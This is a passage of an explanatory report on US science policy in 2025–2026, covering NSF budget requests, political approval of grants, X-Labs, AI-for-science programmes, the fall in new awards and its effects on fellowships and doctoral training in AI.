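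The administration has responded by giving political appointees more power over grants. An August 2025 executive order requires senior appointees to review discretionary awards. A rule that the White House budget office proposed in May 2026 would require them to approve each one.

Kratsios defends political accountability on democratic grounds, arguing that an elected government should decide what public money is for and that scientists should then be free to design and carry out the research. He adds that grant recipients often review grants too, and so protect a consensus they share. At the July hearing, he said the proposed rule was necessary because of a "real decline" in grants for groundbreaking ideas, and that NSF awards would still depend on merit, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

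Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have criticised the rule. April McClain Delaney, a Democratic member of Congress, feared that money for new research organisations would depend on their relations with the administration. Other Democrats said the rule could make political interference permanent.

The rule also goes further than Kratsios's democratic argument requires. A government can set priorities without approving each grant, and Congress and NSF's directors have long done so through budgets and calls for proposals. The rule wouldn't make reviewers bolder either. A golden ticket gives power to an expert who has read a proposal and wants to take a risk on it, whereas the rule adds an appointee who can reject any grant and probably knows less about the field.

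### Industry's growing share of basic research

American companies spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, by Kratsios's figures, more than three times as much as government and higher education combined. (Panchanathan's figure of $250 billion evidently covered something narrower.) Companies have historically spent most of their research and development money on developing products. But they now rival universities in how much basic research they do, and the federal government in how much they fund. Kratsios cites the transformer as one example of such research. He concludes that public funding should adjust, and the memorandum directs it towards work with distant and widely shared benefits that companies have little reason to fund.

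This argument is especially strong in AI, where universities cannot match the largest companies' spending on computing and many academic projects would duplicate work that companies are doing faster. Kratsios and Vought do not want the government's main AI effort to go into areas "where private capital is already abundant". That gives the administration a reason to cut AI research at NSF even while calling AI a priority.

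Critics reply that private money cannot replace NSF, and one of Kratsios's examples, the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, supports them. Two of the three scientists who shared the prize, for work on the structure of proteins, came from a corporate AI laboratory. The third began with NSF money and later relied heavily on philanthropy. All three depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that more than 60,000 experimental scientists had built and shared freely. Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist whom Trump had removed from the National Science Board, objected that the administration was pursuing commercial technology at the expense of basic research and training.

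### X-Labs and the move away from universities

Kratsios wants the government to put individual scientists ahead of "legacy institutions", chiefly universities. NSF gives most of its money to groups led by university professors. According to a study he cites, scientists spend nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork. Universities also charge overheads averaging more than 40% for medical research, though they often accept 10% to 15% from private funders. He recommends expanding portable awards such as the Graduate Research Fellowship.

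He also wants to train more Americans. In 2024 about half of new doctoral graduates in computer science and mathematics with confirmed plans held temporary visas. But replacing them with Americans would take more fellowships and research posts for American students, and a smaller NSF would probably have fewer to offer.

NSF launched X-Labs in May 2026 to tackle problems too large for a professor's group, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years. An X-Lab is an independent team of full-time scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs working on a specific technical problem. Applicants send a written proposal, and NSF may invite the best to present in person. NSF then negotiates a schedule of milestones with each winner and ties payment to meeting them. It does this through a flexible agreement called an "other transaction" instead of a grant. The NSF solicitation allows a team up to $1.5 million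 for a preliminary phase to get organised, and a full X-Lab up to $50 million a year.

X-Labs closely resemble the focused research organisations that the AI Action Plan recommends. The science policy analyst Caleb Watney proposed an earlier version of the idea in *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, with 20 laboratories each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year from the existing budgets of NSF and two other agencies. NSF's programme is much smaller. Spread evenly over the decade, $1.5 billion would support only three teams at a time at the maximum rate.

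The Good Science Project, which supports funding whole teams, points out that an orchestra does not make its principal viola player apply for grants to cover her own salary. The Federation of American Scientists also favours the X-Labs experiment, and notes that universities can use it to let their researchers bypass internal administration.

It is less clear whether X-Labs will take money from ordinary university research. Stone says the new organisations will complement universities. Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists does not think the two must compete for money, but says in *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding* that the timing of the announcements and the rhetoric around them make this "very hard to see". The same article cites a *Nature* report that NSF had stopped new funding for several prominent universities.

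Moving money from professors to X-Labs could also leave fewer people qualified to do AI research, even if the labs produce better technology than university groups. Kratsios thinks permanent professional staff are better than students at large engineering projects, but he considers universities the best place to train researchers. By December 2026 NSF had announced five X-Lab topics but had listed no winning teams on the programme's page. Only one topic, "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems", had a title that was plainly about AI.

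### AI for science and research on AI

The Genesis Mission, the administration's largest research programme involving AI, concerns the use of AI for science, such as a chemist using a model to look for a new catalyst. This differs from research on AI itself, such as a computer scientist studying why the model gives wrong answers. Trump launched the mission in November 2025 and told the Department of Energy to connect federal supercomputers, laboratories, scientific data and AI systems in a single platform. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. By March 2026 the department had signed agreements with 24 outside organisations and chosen 26 scientific and technical challenges.

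*Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* announced NSF's contributions on 22 July, beginning with a call to researchers about AI-enabled discovery. Two weeks later, NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs. The hubs will give researchers, students and teachers access to computing and data through partnerships between states, universities, companies and charities.

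Kratsios says NSF is also putting an initial $380 million into laboratories that scientists can program and run remotely. The AI Action Plan calls for such laboratories, although NSF had requested proposals a week before the plan appeared. The fiscal 2027 request includes $81.5 million to continue building a national facility for shared academic computing, led by the University of Texas at Austin. NSF's national AI institutes, which combine research on AI with applications in fields such as farming, were running before this policy.

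At the July hearing, Kratsios pledged $5 billion for AI in science, more than the White House had requested for all of NSF, excluding its Antarctic ship. The money will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities. But Kovac reports that it will be drawn from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and does not identify any of it as new. Kratsios also said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The money therefore seems to come from agencies' existing budgets, so NSF's contribution would reduce what it can spend on other things. When members of Congress asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, Kratsios said he did not know the details and that the agency needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds.

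Congress has provided some dedicated money for related work. A July 2025 law, which predates both the Genesis Mission and the $5 billion pledge, gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and its nuclear security agency $115 million to use AI in national security.

Kratsios again answers the objection that all this neglects research on AI itself by saying that private investors already pay for it. That is a good reason not to fund university versions of commercial chatbots, but a weaker one for cutting work on interpretability or robustness. The AI Action Plan recommends that the government support such work, and a company may not be able to keep the benefits for itself. The July memorandum's priorities in mathematics and computer science include algorithms, cryptography and statistics but do not name machine learning.

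The fiscal 2027 request does seek more money for one kind of AI research, testing advanced models for their abilities and security risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that does this testing, would receive another $16 million, bringing its budget to $27 million. The White House cited the AI Action Plan to justify the increase, which would help pay for 34 new government posts but probably for little university research or doctoral training.

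## What budgets, awards and fellowships show

Budget documents and award records provide evidence on two disputed claims: that the White House spared AI research, and that universities are training fewer AI researchers. The evidence on the first claim is much better than on the second.

### AI in the fiscal 2026 request

NSF reports its AI spending as one total for all its directorates. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of the first budget request, raises this total from $635.65 million in fiscal 2024 to $655.23 million in fiscal 2026, an increase of 3.1%. The comparison skips fiscal 2025 because NSF had not yet decided how to divide that year's money.

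The computing directorate would have lost 65% of its budget, according to NSF's *National Science Foundation Summary Table*, and its AI research would have shrunk too.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing directorate, total | $989.35 million | $346.27 million | −65% |
| AI in the computing directorate | $342.18 million | $284.54 million | −17% |
| Everything else in the computing directorate | $647.17 million | $61.73 million | −90% |
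| AI in the rest of NSF | $293.47 million | $370.69 million | +26% |
| AI line, total | $635.65 million | $655.23 million | +3% |

AI's share of the computing directorate's budget would have risen from about 35% to 82%. All the planned growth in NSF's AI spending was in other fields. NSF planned to raise AI spending in biology from $20 million to $50 million while cutting the biology directorate by more than 70%, so AI's share there would have risen from under 3% to 22%. In engineering, it would have risen from 11% to 45%. Much of this money would probably have paid for using AI in other sciences, which does little for research on AI itself.

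NSF cautions that its AI total may overlap with its totals for other topics. In the computing directorate, NSF must have counted some projects more than once. The amounts it listed there for AI, quantum science, wireless technology, manufacturing, microelectronics and biotechnology add up to $361.57 million, which is $15 million more than the directorate's entire budget.

The overlap makes the 90% cut less drastic than it looks. NSF's description of its AI work includes networking designed for AI, specialised hardware, and software engineering for AI programs. Some of the computing research that Duffy and Elbaum feared for could have survived under the AI label, though $62 million would have left very little for research without that label. Four of the directorate's five smaller topics fall by almost exactly 65%, the same as the directorate as a whole, so NSF seems to have applied a formula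 to them before deciding which projects to drop.

Congress rejected this request, so these figures are evidence of the White House's priorities and not of what happened to researchers.

### Why the same amount for AI became a 32% cut

The second request, for fiscal 2027, has the same AI total, $655.23 million. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists it as a 32.1% cut because the base year is now fiscal 2025, for which NSF had planned $965.18 million. Measured from fiscal 2024, it would still be a 3.1% increase.

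The amounts for the computing directorate, quantum science and biotechnology also match the first request exactly. The White House therefore probably reused its earlier plan rather than newly deciding to cut AI by a third. The plan would still mean less money for researchers if NSF really spent $965 million on AI in 2025.

The AI line's 52% growth between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain, since NSF's overall budget did not grow. The computing directorate's budget fell over the same period, from $989 million to $933 million. *Federal budget authority for General science and basic research*, from NSF's statistics centre (NCSES), counts only research and development and shows a similar fall, from $910 million to $852 million.

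NSF's total for networking and information technology research, which overlaps heavily with AI, rose by $196 million, while its AI line rose by $330 million. Some of the AI increase therefore probably came from existing computing research that NSF had redirected towards AI or had begun to count as AI. The second request doesn't divide the 2025 total by directorate, so the amounts redirected and relabelled are unknown.

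Besides research grants, the AI line includes education, shared computing, test facilities and help for small businesses. In the second request, NSF promised to support research on interpretability, control and robustness, as the AI Action Plan recommends, but did not say how much it would spend.

### Congress's 5% limit and the fiscal 2026 spending plan

For fiscal 2026 Congress gave NSF's main research account $7,176.5 million, the same as in fiscal 2024. In the report accompanying the spending law, it also told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level, according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026). Agencies usually follow such reports, but the reports do not have the same legal force as the law. In June, Eos' *NSF cuts hundreds of science program budgets* reported that NSF appeared to be defying the limit.

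Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared NSF's 2026 spending plan with 2024 and found that funding for the technology directorate rose 46%, from $618 million to $901 million. The six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16%, and each fell by more than 5%. Funding fell 40% for the social sciences, 27% for biology, 22% for geosciences and 17% for engineering.

These percentages imply that the two remaining directorates, computing and the mathematical and physical sciences, lost between 6% and 9% of their combined budget. Since each lost more than 5%, the computing directorate must have lost between 5% and about 15%. That cut was larger than Congress wanted but far smaller than the 65% the White House requested. Most of it may date from 2025, when the directorate lost nearly 6%.

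The technology directorate gained only about a third of what the older directorates lost. Most of the rest went to polar research, support services and programmes that span several fields. The shift still matters for training, because about 80% of NSF's research and education money goes to colleges and universities, whereas the law required 41% of the technology directorate's 2025 budget to go to small businesses.

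NSF has not explained the shift publicly. In an internal memo that *Science* obtained, and Widder quotes, NSF told programme officers to withdraw awards they had already recommended, adding "Please do not communicate anything to PIs" (principal investigators, who lead the projects). Some NSF employees told *Science* they suspected the money was going to X-Labs. Another told *Nature* that NSF had put $1 billion into a central account, mostly for a programme of major research challenges in fields such as AI and advanced materials, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Nature* report. If that is right, AI researchers could recover some of the money later by competing for larger projects.

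Over the year, NSF also withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). A White House budget document, OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities*, gives a larger estimate of $1.7 billion in research money carried into a new fiscal year, apparently the one that began in October 2026.

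Researchers may still receive this money, because NSF has two years to spend each appropriation and can use the 2026 money until the end of September 2027. Kei Koizumi of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Physics Today that using it in the second year would be unusual, because NSF has traditionally committed its money in the first.

### The fall in new grants

NSF made far fewer new awards in both 2025 and 2026, but the reasons were different.

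| Fiscal year | New awards | Money committed | New Graduate Research Fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 11,000 | about $8 billion | 2,036 |
| 2025 | about 8,700 | $8.17 billion | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 6,200 by 17 September | $6.3 billion by 17 September | 2,599 |

NSF spent about as much in 2025 as the year before but on fewer awards, according to a *Science* analysis summarised in Briefly's *Total NSF, NIH Funding Didn't Plunge in Fiscal 2025*. This was partly because NSF paid for more awards up front, as Kratsios and Vought later recommended for long awards. Paying up front for a three-year, $600,000 project takes $600,000 from the first year's budget instead of $200,000, but frees money in the next two years. NSF cut the number of new grants paid in instalments from 2,600 to 1,100 in 2025 and paid some older grants early. An NSF employee told *Science* that the agency wanted fewer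 future commitments in case Trump's proposed cut went through.

Up-front payment on its own would reduce the number of new awards only until the instalments on older grants ended. It therefore makes the 2025 fall in new awards look worse than the loss of research money, although the students and professors who missed out that year may not have been able to wait for the number to recover.

Spending also fell in 2026. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that, as of 17 September, NSF had made 28% fewer awards and committed 22% less money than at the same time a year earlier. An NSF spokesman told Physics Today that the agency was focusing on longer and larger awards and that the government shutdown in late 2025 had affected their timing. Larger awards can explain the drop in the number of grants, but not the $1.8 billion drop in the money committed.

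*Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) reports that the shutdown lasted 43 days and that the White House was also late in releasing NSF's money. In April, NSF also put new awards to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale on hold. The hold and earlier delays stalled 33 proposals from those universities and their collaborators. By the end of May, NSF had lifted the hold for all but Princeton. These delays help explain the very low counts in the first half of the year, but the shutdown ended in November, so it does little to explain a shortfall in September.

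Many of the most alarming numbers date from before the summer. Agarwal reports in *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* that NSF had made only 2,179 awards by 5 July, 63% below the 2021–24 average for that date. It then made about 4,000 more in under eleven weeks, and by 17 September the total was 45% below the average for a full year. Wen reports that NSF had last made so few awards in the early 1980s. Scott Delaney of Grant Witness told Quinn that NSF had in effect finished making awards for the year, so the final count was probably close to 6,200.

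The computing directorate had made 474 awards by 5 July, 43% fewer than its 2021–24 average of 838 by that date. The fall was smaller than across NSF as a whole, so computing's share of all new awards rose from 14% to 22%. The directorate's full-year total must be higher, and probably much higher, because NSF made many awards in July and August.

Computing thus seems to have suffered less than most fields, which fits the claim by NSF employees that the agency favoured AI. Grants in the social sciences also suggest this. Wen reports that the few new ones went mainly to AI, the neuroscience of thought, and decision-making, while sociology and economics got none. But *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that awards in mathematics, which AI research draws on heavily, had fallen by more than 30% by early September.

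These counts don't show whether NSF spared AI research, because the computing directorate also funds other work, such as databases and networks. NSF left the 2026 column of its AI table blank in the second request. When it fills that column in, a breakdown by directorate and type of research would show whether AI grants declined. Outside researchers could also classify NSF's public award records. They would have to read the abstracts carefully, because applicants have good reason to mention AI when they think NSF prefers it, and a keyword search would count those projects too.

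There is also no success rate for AI proposals yet. If NSF received as many research proposals in 2026 as it had expected in 2025, and research grants fell by the same 28% as all awards, the overall success rate would have dropped from 18% to about 13%. The 7% rate that critics often cite is a projection from the second request, under which NSF would make only 2,100 research grants.

### Graduate Research Fellowships

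The number of new Graduate Research Fellowships fell sharply in 2025 and then reached a record in 2026. In April 2025 NSF announced 1,000 fellowships, about half the usual number. After protests it added 500, mostly in fields the administration favoured, including AI and quantum science.

The number of new fellowships was low in 2025 partly because NSF set aside the money for all three years of each one at once. This raised its commitment to the programme from $228 million in 2024 to $387 million in 2025, according to Grant Witness (2026). In February 2026, Grant Witness expected the same practice to leave only about 1,100 new fellowships that year.

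NSF instead awarded a record 2,599 fellowships. At the 2025 rate of about $258,000 per new fellow, they would have cost $670 million, more than twice the $285 million Congress had provided for the programme. NSF therefore probably went back to paying for at least some fellowships one year at a time. The record number is good news for students, but NSF will have to find money for many of these fellows in 2027 and 2028.

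NSF awarded 103 fellowships in AI or machine learning in 2026, 17% more than in 2025, according to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*. That implies about 88 in 2025. The whole programme grew by 73%, so AI's share fell from nearly 6% to 4%. Fellowships in fields funded by the engineering directorate grew much faster, from 406 to 914, and those in biology rose from 214 to 486. The AI and machine learning label probably misses some students who use or study AI in other fields.

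NSF also barred second-year graduate students from applying, including some who had put off applying because they expected another chance. Between January and April 2026, NSF returned at least 65 applicants' proposals without review, although it said the number had not changed substantially. The record therefore doesn't mean that every group of students had a better chance than before.

The extra fellowships can make up for only a small part of the missing grants. In early July the computing directorate was 364 awards behind its usual pace, and there were only about 15 more AI fellows than in 2025. NSF may have closed much of the gap in awards by September, but a research grant often supports one or more doctoral students, so even a modest shortfall could affect more students than the extra fellowships support.

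### Doctoral students and departures

The second request includes projections that NSF would support 13,000 graduate students in fiscal 2027, down from 40,200 in fiscal 2025, and 1,000 postdoctoral researchers, down from 4,500. These figures cover every field, and the projected declines depend on Congress passing a budget very similar to the one it had already refused.

Not all of those 27,200 students would have to leave research. NSF supports only about 4% of American graduate students in science and engineering, and universities pay many others to teach. The share is low partly because the total includes master's students, who usually pay their own way, so NSF probably supports a larger share of doctoral students in computing.

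Most evidence of the effects so far comes from universities' own reports. Agarwal writes that the uncertainty is already reducing the number of doctoral students that major universities can support and admit in important fields. Many universities had been covering the gaps with their own money, and some of those funds were running out. At one university, successful proposals were waiting an average of 395 days for an award. A researcher elsewhere had dismissed a senior postdoctoral researcher and a staff member because two promised grants never arrived. The same researcher could no longer take on the usual 10 to 12 undergraduate assistants.

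One official said the university had "lost outstanding faculty to European institutions and industry". These accounts make claims of harm to training credible, but they are anonymous and come from an association campaigning for more NSF money. None includes figures for computing, so they cannot show how many AI researchers have left or how many doctoral places have disappeared.

A fall in computing doctorates could have other causes. Because so many doctoral students in computing hold temporary visas, stricter visa rules could reduce admissions even at well-funded departments. High pay at AI companies gives students a reason to skip a doctorate and professors a reason to leave universities. Fewer students are also enrolling in computer science, which may eventually leave departments with fewer doctoral applicants and fewer teaching jobs to fund doctoral students.

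NSF's statistics centre surveys graduate students every year and records how the government supports them. Its results for 2025 and 2026 should show whether fewer computing students have NSF support and whether other sources have replaced it. Separating the effect of the NSF cuts from other causes, such as visas and company pay, would also require admissions records from individual departments. If departments that relied heavily on NSF cut their doctoral places much more than similar departments that relied on it less, visas and company pay would be unlikely to explain the difference. To measure departures, researchers would need to follow the same students and professors over several years and compare how often they left before and after 2025.
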